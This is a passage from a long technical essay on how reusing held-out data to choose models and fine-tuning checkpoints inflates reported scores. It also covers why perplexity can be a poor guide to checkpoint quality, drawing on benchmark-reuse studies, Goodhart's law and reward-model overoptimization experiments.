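The ranges cover the eight architectures. The run-to-run standard deviation measures how much the test accuracy of the model chosen on validation data varied over the 30 runs, each with new data splits, settings and seeds.

The gap was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, but this is not very informative, since a quantity that is never negative will pass such a test given enough runs. The gap averaged 0.12 points on CIFAR-10. On MRPC it averaged 1.3 points, or about ten more correct answers out of 750. The average gap was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation in 35 of the 40 combinations, and at most 1.25 times as large in the rest.

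To see whether the choice of data affected comparisons, Fregonara and colleagues averaged each architecture's accuracy over its 30 runs and ranked the eight architectures under both rules. The rankings were identical on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and RTE, which gives a rank correlation of 1. On MRPC and CoLA one pair of neighbours changed places, for a Spearman correlation of 0.976. The two models in the MRPC pair differed by 0.30 points, against a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.34, so neither rule could really separate them. The top model was the same on every benchmark. Tuning on the test set raised all the scores by a similar amount, although weaker models tended to gain a little more on most benchmarks. (All this assumes that every model gets the same treatment. A test-tuned model has an unfair advantage over a validation-tuned one, as they acknowledge.)

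They also checked whether tuning on the test set leads to worse models. They scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 images collected in the same way as the original. The validation-chosen models averaged 86.16 per cent and the test-chosen models 86.12 per cent, a difference well within the noise. Choosing on the test half had inflated the score on that half but had not led to worse models.

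### Why 30 candidates behave like two or four

Part of the explanation is that some settings are better than others. If all 30 models in a run were equally good, the two halves would pick the same one in only about 3.3 per cent of runs. The actual share was far higher. The gap was zero in 41.2 per cent of runs on MNIST-1D, 48.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 12.9 per cent on MRPC. In at least nine out of ten of those runs, both rules had chosen the same setting, and in the rest, two different settings tied. A larger search did not change this much. When Fregonara and colleagues gave one MNIST-1D network 100 settings per run and 10,000 test examples, the gap was zero in 16 of 30 runs, compared with 17 of 30 before.

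The average gap over all runs is a better guide to the bias than these percentages. A gap of zero means that the validation data would have led to the same model, but the reported score can still be biased. Suppose there are only two candidates, equally good and with independent errors. The two rules will agree half the time by chance, and in those runs the winning score is still too high on average because it is the higher of two noisy scores.

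The other part of the explanation is that models trained for the same task make similar mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues measured this on 66 ImageNet models in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). Across the 2,145 pairs of models, both were right or both were wrong on an average of 85 per cent of the images. Models with the same accuracies but independent mistakes would have matched on 62 per cent. All 66 models were right on the same 27.8 per cent of the images and wrong on the same 4.7 per cent. Like the shared error in the optimism formula, these images, about a third of the set, cannot affect which model scores highest.

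Similarity limits overfitting because, when two models nearly always agree and one has an accurate score, the other's score cannot be far off. Adding a near-copy to the list of candidates therefore hardly increases the chance that some score is badly wrong. Mania and colleagues turned this into a bound. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the standard calculation guarantees that 257,397 models can all have measured accuracies within one point of the truth, with 95 per cent probability. Taking the observed similarity into account raises that number about fourfold.

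They found the same pattern in a setting much closer to checkpoint selection. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 with random settings, saved ten checkpoints from each, and kept the 1,235 checkpoints with at least 50 per cent accuracy. Pairs of these were also much more similar than expected by chance. In an automated search over network designs, where earlier results guide later trials, 20 randomly selected designs had an average accuracy of 96.8 per cent and matched on 97.5 per cent of images, compared with the 93.8 per cent expected at that accuracy if their mistakes were independent. The figures for ImageNet and for the design search both correspond to a correlation r of about 0.6 in the optimism formula, which would reduce optimism by a little over a third. Checkpoints from a single run probably have a higher correlation.

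The ratio of the gap to the run-to-run standard deviation shows the combined effect of real differences and shared mistakes. It averages about 0.5 on the two image benchmarks and a little under 1 on MRPC, whereas 30 independent and equally good candidates would give about 2.0. Two such candidates would give roughly 0.5 and four would give about 1, so the search over 30 settings led to about as much overfitting as choosing among two to four such candidates.

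### Benchmarks that survived years of reuse

Before anyone ran such controlled experiments, researchers studied benchmarks that a whole field had reused for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could, and scored existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

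The accuracy losses do not fit the pattern that reusing a test set would produce. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, later models should have lost the most, because they came out of more rounds of tuning, but they lost the least. Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set went with 1.69 extra points on the new one, and the figure for ImageNet was 1.11. The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered almost the original ImageNet accuracies by including only the easiest of the images they had collected.

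This is good evidence about how models compare with each other, but weaker evidence about how much reuse inflates their scores. If reuse had raised every model's score by the same two points, the slope would be unchanged, and those two points couldn't be separated from the rest of the overall drop. The study shows that small decisions about which data to include can change a score by far more than selection did in the experiments with 30 settings.

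Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided the problem of harder images by using machine-learning competitions on Kaggle. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors can see their public scores during the competition and tune against them, but the private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. The difference between the two scores therefore estimates how much competitors overfitted to the public part.

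Roelofs and colleagues examined 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was mostly within two points in either direction and centred on zero. Of the five competitions with larger differences, three had very small test sets, one had a split that was not properly random, and one used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Among the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, the effects were typically below one point. Finer statistical tests found more irregularities in the top submissions than in each team's first attempt, so they don't rule out mild overfitting.

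Their data include 29 competitions scored by log loss, the same loss used for language models but computed on labels instead of tokens. These competitions are the closest this literature has to a large test on perplexity. The results were similar, with differences centred on zero and a tail of outliers. But Kaggle released only overall scores, not the loss on each example, so the researchers could not calculate how much variation to expect by chance.

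Many people had expected these studies to find more overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, calls its absence a deep surprise. Newer work on smaller models provides similar evidence. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), Schneider, Bischl and Feurer found no overtuning in about 60 per cent of searches. Overtuning occurs when a search moves to a setting with a better validation score but worse performance on new data. The historical studies are less independent than they may appear, though, because Benjamin Recht and Ludwig Schmidt co-wrote the ImageNet, Kaggle and model-similarity papers.

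### Hardt on rankings and scores

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who worked on the Kaggle and model-similarity papers, has developed this evidence into a general account of benchmarks. He summarises it in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which has the same title as his 2026 book. He writes that, according to statistical theory, researchers should have locked test sets away, but they put them on the internet for everyone to use. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they drove a decade of progress even though, by that theory, they should have failed.

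Hardt's explanation is that rankings replicate even though scores don't. He describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers built to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, the architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt therefore considers rankings the main scientific product of a benchmark.

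He does not extend this to current language models. Nobody outside the developer knows what text a model has seen, and a worse model may score higher because its training data resembled the test. Benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking are also fragile, because adding a weak model can change the order at the top. The introduction to his October 2026 interview in Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, described his view of AI benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

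Hardt's position only partly supports the lenient view. It supports a researcher who compares two fine-tuning methods on the same data and reports which did better, but not one who reports a perplexity of 11.8 as a fact about her model, because he agrees that such numbers do not carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one.

### Random search, accuracy and small test sets

Fregonara and colleagues used random search in their experiments, so no trial depended on earlier results. They accept that this is a mild form of tuning and that Bayesian optimisation, or a person adjusting settings by hand, could produce larger gaps. They answer that the alarming theoretical results assume an adversary who designs each query to exploit the last answer, which is not how ordinary searches work. The objection is weaker for checkpoints, because the checkpoints of one run are a fixed list that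 the selection set does not affect. But it does apply once a researcher looks at the held-out curve, changes the learning rate and starts again.

The inflation may also grow with the number of trials. The test with 100 settings used one small network and artificial data. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks, changing only the random seeds. The best validation score was still rising after hundreds of runs. Some seeds may well be better than others, but the best of many noisy scores would keep rising even if all the seeds were equally good.

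All five benchmarks used accuracy, and it is unclear whether the results for perplexity would be better or worse. Every small change in a model's probabilities affects the loss, but it affects accuracy only if it changes the model's answer. One very unlikely token can also add a great deal to the loss, while a single example adds at most one mistake to an error count. On the other hand, the correlation between the losses of checkpoints from one run may be well above the 0.6 estimated for image classifiers. Fregonara and colleagues did not test regression, where models predict quantities instead of classes, but they cite earlier work suggesting that overfitting from reuse may be more severe there.

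The most serious weakness in this argument is that the effect on small datasets can be large enough to pass for an improvement. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that people will reuse. MRPC had about 750 per run and RTE about 509, which is closer to the amount of held-out data in a typical fine-tuning project. The gaps were 1 to 1.6 points on MRPC and up to 2.8 on RTE. Counting tokens instead of documents would not help much, because tokens from the same document are correlated, as are recordings from the same person, which is why 4,000 recordings from seven people are a small sample.

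Fregonara and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to small evaluation sets and noisy fine-tuning, which make the best setting differ more often between the validation and test halves. They argue that the gaps are still about the same size as the run-to-run variation and do not meaningfully change the rankings. Their point about rankings is fair for averages over 30 runs, but most papers report far fewer. With a standard deviation of 1.3 points, a single run could easily put two neighbouring models in the wrong order under either rule.

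The comparison with run-to-run variation is less reassuring than it looks. An accuracy of 84 per cent measured on 750 examples has a standard error of 1.34 points, which is almost exactly the run-to-run standard deviation on MRPC. The figures for the other benchmarks are also close to their standard errors. Run-to-run variation is therefore mostly the sampling error of the test set, and both it and the gap shrink as the test set grows. A gap can be small relative to this variation and still be large in points. Averaging over repeated runs also reduces the sampling error but not the bias. Over 30 runs on MRPC, the noise in the average falls to about 0.24 points, while the gap is still 1.3.

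If these ratios also hold for perplexity, they can be applied to the example with 200 documents, where the standard error of the loss is 0.035 nats. At the image benchmarks' ratio of about 0.5, a checkpoint with a true perplexity of 12 would have a reported perplexity of about 11.8. At a ratio of 1, close to the MRPC average, the reported perplexity would be about 11.6, and a researcher could mistake the difference for the benefit of a better training method.

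## The case that perplexity is the wrong target

The first two views disagree about how closely a reported perplexity matches the checkpoint's true perplexity. The third view is that choosing by perplexity at all is a bigger mistake than reusing the selection set. With unlimited held-out text, the researcher with 20 checkpoints would know the true perplexity of each, but she still wouldn't know which one writes the best summaries of case notes.

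The objection matters because, in fine-tuning, the checkpoint with the lowest loss often isn't the most useful one, and simple arithmetic explains much of this mismatch.

### A better checkpoint with a worse perplexity

Suppose a test has ten questions with two possible answers each, and a model picks the answer it gives the higher probability. Checkpoint A, from early in a run, gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 on six questions and 0.45 on the other four. Checkpoint B, from later in the run, gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on eight questions and 0.01 on the other two.

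| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Total loss on questions it gets right | 3.59 | 0.08 |
| Total loss on questions it gets wrong | 3.19 | 9.21 |
| Average loss, in nats | 0.678 | 0.929 |
| Perplexity | 1.97 | 2.53 |

Anyone who chooses by perplexity keeps A. Two questions account for 99 per cent of B's loss, and B's perplexity is worse than the exactly 2 that a model would score by always giving both answers a probability of 0.5. More data would not change the choice, because on a million questions with the same proportions the perplexities would still be 1.97 for A and 2.53 for B. A would also have the lower perplexity on a fresh test set.

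The imbalance comes from the logarithm. If a model raises the probability of a right answer from 0.9 to 0.99, its loss on that question falls by 0.095 nats. If it lowers the probability from 0.1 to 0.01, the loss rises by 2.3 nats, enough to cancel 24 of those improvements. Loss can't fall below zero, but it grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

Fine-tuning tends to turn a model like A into a model like B. Each pass over the training examples pushes the probabilities of their tokens closer to 1, and the model usually becomes more confident on new text too, whether or not it is right. After some point, confident errors raise the held-out loss more than improvements on other tokens lower it, even if the number of right answers is still rising.

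In open-ended writing, held-out loss depends on the probability of one reference response, even though many others would be just as good. A model that concentrates its probability on one good way of answering gives less to the reference's wording, so its loss can rise while its answers get no worse. The calculation also has the model predict each word from the reference's earlier words, so it never tests how the model continues from words it wrote itself.

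Still, B is overconfident. It gives its preferred answer a probability of 99 per cent on every question but is right on only 80 per cent of them, so its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. This is easy to correct after training. Dividing B's log-odds by about 3.3 turns 0.99 into 0.8 and 0.01 into 0.2, which lowers its perplexity to 1.65 without changing any answers. Perplexity therefore depends on both how good the answers are and how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and for many uses only the answers matter.

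### Developers who passed over the lowest loss

A well-known example is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The developers first fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on responses written by hired labellers. The model was overfitting by held-out loss after one epoch, but further epochs improved both human ratings and the score from a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer. The developers chose the final model by its reward model score on validation data.

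In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples for 15 epochs. They found that perplexity did not correlate with response quality, so they picked checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 held-out prompts. These prompts had no reference responses on which to compute perplexity. For the final comparison with other models, they used a separate set of 300 prompts.

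Neither paper gives the scores of the rejected checkpoints where it describes its choice. In *Instruct-SkillMix*, Kaur, Park and colleagues (2024) published scores for every checkpoint in a run. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 4,000 synthetic questions and answers and saved a checkpoint after each of 15 epochs. Each checkpoint answered 100 held-out questions, and GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, judged whether each answer was better than a reference answer. A checkpoint's win rate is the percentage of these comparisons it won, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers. Kaur and colleagues also measured every checkpoint on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark of 805 questions that uses the same kind of judge.

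| Epoch | Held-out loss | Perplexity | Win rate on 100 held-out questions | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 3.4 | 20.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 3.3 | 20.4% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 1.30 | 3.7 | 37.0% | 28.2% |
| 7 | 1.61 | 5.0 | 45.5% | 29.7% |
| 11 | 2.19 | 8.9 | 52.8% | 29.8% |
| 15 | 2.24 | 9.4 | 44.1% | 30.8% |

Selecting by loss would have kept epoch 2, but Kaur and colleagues kept epoch 11. Its perplexity was nearly three times as high, yet its win rate on AlpacaEval was 29.8 per cent, against 16.5 per cent for epoch 2. This 13-point difference is far larger than any optimism described so far, and it was measured on questions that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

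The figures are much weaker evidence for epoch 11 in particular. From epoch 7 onwards, every checkpoint had an AlpacaEval win rate between 28.1 and 30.8 per cent, and the last one did best. Over the same epochs, the win rate on the 100 held-out questions ranged from 38.5 to 52.8 per cent, which is not surprising because a win rate on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points. These nine checkpoints averaged 44.3 per cent on the held-out questions, so if they were equally good, the winner's 52.8 per cent was about 8.5 points too high. Choosing a checkpoint by its answers instead of its loss does not stop the winning score from being too high, and a noisy measure can make the error larger. Kaur and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting the AlpacaEval result.

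A win rate is also a proxy. In their main experiments, Kaur and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo both to generate the training data and as the judge, so some of the gain may come from imitating a style that the judge prefers. They note that AlpacaEval rankings broadly agree with human rankings. Style is therefore unlikely to explain a near-doubling of the win rate, but it could explain differences of a point or two.

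*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a later paper, cites Ruan and colleagues (2025) and Kaur and colleagues as reasons to select checkpoints on held-out answers and not on likelihood alone. In its own runs, the checkpoints with the lowest loss were slightly less accurate on average than the last ones. Similarly, the agents described earlier that learned from a stronger model's demonstrations had their lowest loss in the first epoch but their best results later.

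Developers can choose a checkpoint by something other than perplexity and still report scores on data they used to compare checkpoints. Shi and Chen (2026), in *Paritok-4B*, fine-tuned a small model to shorten the files and tool outputs that coding agents reread at every step. They argue that loss measures agreement with one reference answer, not usefulness to the agent. They compared their last five checkpoints on 100 held-out passages and found little difference, so they released the one from step 2,000 because it alone passed all four of their tests on realistic workloads. The final checkpoint matched the reference answers most closely but shortened the text least. They give only training loss, so it is unclear which checkpoint held-out perplexity would have chosen. Their paper reports the released checkpoint's scores on the same 100 passages. This probably did little harm, because another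 checkpoint scored slightly better on them overall and Shi and Chen say so. They also ran a separate test on 300 programming tasks.

All these cases involve instruction-following or agent tasks, and most involve many passes over a small training set. Confident errors should build up under these conditions. The cases are good evidence that the lowest loss can come much too early, but they don't show that this happens when training for a single epoch on a large body of text.

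### Four ways for a measure to fail

Advocates of this view often appeal to Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four mechanisms by which a proxy can diverge from the goal it stands for. A new test set would help with some of these mechanisms but not others.

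The regressional variant is the simplest. The proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so whatever scores highest on the proxy probably has favourable noise as well as a high true value. If the goal is a low true loss and the proxy is the loss on a selection set, the noise is sampling error and the result is the optimism already derived. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where the true values and the noise are independent and normally distributed. Applied to checkpoints, it is

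expected true advantage = measured advantage × v/(v + e),

where v is the variance of the checkpoints' true losses and e is the variance of the errors they do not share. If v and e are equal, a checkpoint whose measured loss is 0.02 nats better than average has a true loss only about 0.01 nats better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the variant that seems easiest to beat, by using Bayes' theorem, and Smith and Winkler's correction with prior estimates does just that.

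A new test set corrects only for sampling noise. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is only partly correlated with skill, however accurately we measure it. Similarly, a checkpoint's true loss is only partly correlated with how useful the checkpoint is.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind-speed instruments that read too low above the speeds they were designed for, so the usual relationship between measured wind and damage fails in a storm. People trust perplexity partly because models with very different perplexities usually do differ in quality, but that is weak evidence about a handful of similar checkpoints near the bottom of one held-out curve. In the run that Kaur and colleagues published, loss and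 win rate both improved up to the second epoch, after which one kept improving while the other got worse. Measuring loss on new text from the same source would have shown the same divergence.

The causal variant requires someone to intervene, for example a teacher who raises students' marks without teaching them anything. Choosing among finished checkpoints changes none of them, so the choice itself doesn't create this problem, but it does arise when a researcher changes the recipe to lower perplexity. Scaling down checkpoint B's confidence cut its perplexity from 2.53 to 1.65 without changing any of its answers. The improvement would also appear on new test sets, but someone who only reads the answers gains nothing from it.

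The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals, such as a developer who wants their checkpoint selected. If a public ranking used perplexity on a known collection of text, a developer could raise their model's rank by adding similar text to its training data, without making the model more useful elsewhere. The model would also have an advantage on a new sample from the same collection.

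The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this classification on the grounds that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about, and that a definition wide enough to include it would be very broad. The objection has some force for checkpoints, because the relationship between measured loss and true loss does not collapse when a researcher picks the lowest of 20 noisy losses. The name matters less than the remedy, which is new data for sampling noise and a different measure for nearly every other problem.

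### Selecting harder on a flawed measure

Gao and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on how a proxy diverges from a goal as selection becomes stronger. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. It compared pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. They could then use each small model as a proxy and measure its errors exactly against the gold model.

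In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues measure the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of chosen responses has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it depends only on n. Let u be a response's rank on the proxy as a fraction, so that u = 0.9 means it beats 90 per cent of responses. For a random response, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the highest of n responses, u has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the chosen responses:

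KL = ln n + (n − 1) × E[ln u].

For the highest of n, the average of ln u is −1/n, which gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | 2 | 4 | 20 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, in nats | 0.19 | 0.64 | 2.05 | 5.91 | 10.0 |
| d = √KL | 0.44 | 0.80 | 1.43 | 2.43 | 3.16 |

The gold score followed a simple curve in d:

gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. It starts at zero, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the proxy's own score goes on rising. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from selections of up to 1,000 responses and then confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was less severe. Training the language model by reinforcement learning against the proxy also produced a rise and a fall, with a curve of a slightly different form.

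Well-behaved noise can't explain the fall, because under the regressional formula a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, though by less than the proxy suggests. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant, because strong selection finds responses unlike those the reward model learned from. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the distribution of the noise, meaning the gap between measure and goal, decides which form applies, and that long-tailed distributions make harm more likely.

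Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add that the quantity of preference data also limits the gain. In their model each response has an independent, normally distributed true value with standard deviation σ, and the proxy comes from M comparisons between pairs of responses. For any method of selection,

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM))),

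where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with KL has the same form as Russo and Zou's bound on selection bias, and Aouad and colleagues trace it to that work. They tested the prediction with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of ln M, and this curve explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation. A researcher with few comparisons therefore gains little by selecting harder.

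The comparisons in this model are judgements about the goal itself. More held-out text gives a more precise estimate of loss, but it contains no judgements about which summary is better, so it can't raise the limit in the same way. Gao and colleagues make a related point about reinforcement learning, where developers can reduce the decline by repeatedly collecting new human judgements and training a new reward model. This improves the proxy, which a new test set for perplexity can't do because it only measures the same proxy again.

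### From best-of-n to 20 checkpoints

The regressional part of Goodhart's law applies directly here. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of the law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the goal includes performance on new cases.

The amount of selection is much smaller, however. Choosing the best of 20 independent and interchangeable candidates corresponds to 2.05 nats. If the search over 30 settings in the previous section is a guide, choosing among checkpoints may be more like choosing among two to four independent candidates, which corresponds to between 0.2 and 0.6 nats. These numbers are rough because best-of-n draws its candidates independently from one distribution, while each checkpoint develops from the previous one. The experiment also does not give the values of α and β for perplexity, so it cannot be used to predict how many checkpoints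 it would take for selection to begin to do harm.

Selecting among saved checkpoints also can't lead to the strange responses that caused the decline, because it only picks one of 20 existing models. Most of the optimisation happens earlier, in the thousands of updates that lower the training loss, and those updates would have happened whichever checkpoint the researcher kept.

A mismatch between measure and goal can also make a researcher stop training too early. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the proxy kept improving while the true quality fell, so the danger was optimizing too far. In the run published by Kaur and colleagues, held-out loss got worse while the answers got better. A researcher who selected by loss would have missed some of that improvement, though selection would not have made the model worse.

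The warning applies more directly to the reward models and language-model judges that developers use in place of perplexity, because these are the kind of learned proxy that Gao and colleagues studied. Using one to choose among 15 epochs is probably safe because the selection is mild, but training against its score for thousands of steps is riskier. Their experiment may also understate the problem, since they treated the gold model as the truth and so left out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want.

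### What can be said for perplexity

Perplexity is a steady measure, and many measures of behaviour are not. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied which benchmarks developers can rely on when they use small models to make decisions about large ones. They define

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, over models trained with similar amounts of computing,

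noise = standard deviation / average, over the last few checkpoints of one run.

Noise can be considerable. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of models with a billion parameters varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues compared pairs of small models trained on different data and measured how often the data behind the better small model also produced the better large model. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this rate well, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with it. The researchers propose replacing accuracy with a measure that has a better signal-to-noise ratio, such as perplexity.

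If a researcher has only 200 held-out questions, an accuracy of 80 per cent has a standard error of 2.8 points, so she can't reliably tell apart two checkpoints that differ by one point. Perplexity, unlike accuracy, also registers changes too small to alter an answer. If the checkpoints behave almost identically, she may choose better using perplexity, which is steadier but only roughly related to quality, than using accuracy, which measures quality more directly but is mostly noise at that scale.

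But Heineman and colleagues tested whether a score gives consistent results, not whether it measures what users want. Their test compares rankings of small models with rankings of large models on the same benchmark. They also studied different pretraining datasets, whereas a fine-tuning researcher compares checkpoints from one run. A measure can consistently rank checkpoints by their confidence instead of by what users want. Even a noisy measure would have shown the 13 points lost by choosing epoch 2.

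Other evidence suggests that perplexity tracks ability once models have had the same preparation. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), which Moritz Hardt co-wrote, compared models after fine-tuning each on the same data for a given benchmark. Perplexity was a poor guide to task performance when models were tested as released, but it tracked performance after the shared fine-tuning. This is plausibly because released models differ in how familiar they are with a benchmark's format, and the shared training evens this out.

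That result supports using perplexity to compare different models, which can differ greatly in underlying ability. Checkpoints from one fine-tuning run share the same pretraining and differ mainly in how long they have trained on the new examples. Style and confidence may change most between them, and in those respects loss no longer tracks the quality of answers. So perplexity can rank base models well and still lead to choosing the wrong epoch.

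### When prediction is the goal

The objection doesn't apply when the goal is to predict text well, as in lossless compression. There, the average number of bits needed per token is essentially the loss divided by ln 2. A checkpoint whose true loss is 0.1 nats lower saves about 0.14 bits per token, or about 18 kilobytes over a million tokens. Checkpoint B's overconfidence would be a fault here, because each confident error would take many bits to encode.

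The same is true when another program uses the probabilities. Shi and Chen describe two earlier tools, LLMLingua and Selective Context, that shorten prompts by removing tokens that carry little information according to a small language model. A researcher who fine-tunes a model for this has good reason to care about its probabilities as well as its top answers, although the final test is still whether the shortened prompt works. Linguists and historians may also want to know how predictable one body of text is to a model trained on another, and in that case perplexity is the result they want.

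For such uses, the checkpoint with the lowest true loss is the best one by definition, or close to it. A researcher who chooses by perplexity has the right target, and her only concern is how far the perplexity she reports is below its true value.

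## How much of the gain survives on new data

In the worked example, the reported perplexity of a checkpoint with a true perplexity of 12 ranged from 11.23 to 11.98, depending on the assumed number of documents and correlation between checkpoints. Measurements on real runs can narrow that range, but the best ones for fine-tuning use accuracy, so they only partly answer the question about perplexity.

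### Choosing on one half and scoring on both

Chang, Zhang and Wu made the most direct measurement, in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They analysed 75 fine-tuning runs of open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, covering 24 configurations (combinations of model, task and training set-up), most of them repeated with three random seeds. Each run used roughly 2,700 maths problems or commonsense questions for training and saved 10, 11 or 31 checkpoints. In the median run, the most accurate checkpoint beat the least accurate by 3.5 percentage points, so it seemed that choosing a checkpoint could improve accuracy.

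To find out how much of the gain was real, they split the test questions at random into two halves. They picked the checkpoint with the most correct answers on one half and compared its accuracy with the last checkpoint's on each half. They then swapped the halves, and repeated the procedure over 200 random splits. Each half contained about 660 grade-school maths problems, 250 competition problems or 2,000 commonsense questions, depending on the task.

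| Rule for choosing | Gain over last checkpoint, half used for choosing | Gain over last checkpoint, other half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most correct answers | +1.33 (0.92 to 1.80) | +0.05 (−0.22 to 0.34) | 1.29 (1.01 to 1.59) |
| Most agreement with the other checkpoints | +0.28 (0.08 to 0.51) | −0.03 (−0.21 to 0.17) | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.41) |

All figures are in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

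Nearly all of the gain disappeared on the other half. A researcher who reported the winning score would have claimed an improvement of 1.33 points over finishing the run, but the improvement on new questions was about 0.05. The difference of 1.29 accuracy points estimates the optimism. It is similar to the gaps of 1 to 1.6 points that Fregonara and colleagues found on MRPC.

The agreement rule finds the answer that most checkpoints gave to each question, then picks the checkpoint that gave those answers most often. It never uses the correct answers, but its gain was still inflated by 0.31 points. This is probably because the most common answer is often right, so a checkpoint that happens to match the majority on these particular questions also tends to be right on them. Hiding the labels from the selection rule is therefore not enough to keep a test set independent.

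### What the intervals cover

To calculate the intervals, Chang and colleagues drew 24 configurations at random, with replacement, from the 24 they had, and averaged the results. They did this 20,000 times and took the range that contained the middle 95 per cent of the averages. They kept runs of the same configuration together. Before drawing, they averaged the 200 splits within each run, because resplitting the same questions adds no independent evidence. Counting each split as a separate experiment would have made the intervals far too narrow.

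The interval for the inflation excludes zero by a wide margin. The interval for the surviving gain, −0.22 to 0.34, includes zero, but this doesn't prove that choosing the checkpoint was useless. The data are consistent with a real gain of a third of a point, though that is only about a quarter of the gain on the half used for choosing.

These intervals don't account for variation in the test questions, and many of the configurations share a model family or a dataset, so the intervals may be a weaker guide to new tasks and models than they seem. The last checkpoint may also have been an unusually strong baseline, because every run lowered its learning rate steadily until the end, which often helps the final checkpoints. Choosing a checkpoint might help more in runs that keep a high learning rate.

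### Larger selection sets

In a second analysis, Chang and colleagues chose checkpoints using separate validation examples and tested them on independent questions. They varied the number of validation examples in 60 of the maths runs.

| Rule for choosing | Gain over last checkpoint with 32 examples | With about 310 examples | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most correct answers | −0.31 | +0.01 | 0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) |
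| Most agreement | −0.14 | +0.15 | 0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) |
| Lowest loss | −0.75 | −0.70 | 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) |

With 32 examples, choosing a checkpoint by accuracy did slightly worse on average than not choosing, though the difference could be chance. With about 310 examples, it did about as well, and the chosen checkpoint beat the last one in 9 of 19 configurations and lost in the other 10.

The researchers repeated the analysis on 12 new runs with commonsense questions, using a procedure they had fixed before training. When they chose by accuracy, going from 32 to 1,024 validation questions made the chosen checkpoint 0.87 points better (0.55 to 1.32). Even with 1,024 questions, it was only 0.09 points better than the last checkpoint (−0.06 to 0.22). Because that interval includes zero, they didn't show that choosing a checkpoint is better than using the last one.

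These results concern the quality of the chosen checkpoint, not how much its score is inflated. The split-half experiment kept the size of the halves fixed, so it doesn't show whether inflation shrinks as the selection set grows, as the optimism formula predicts.

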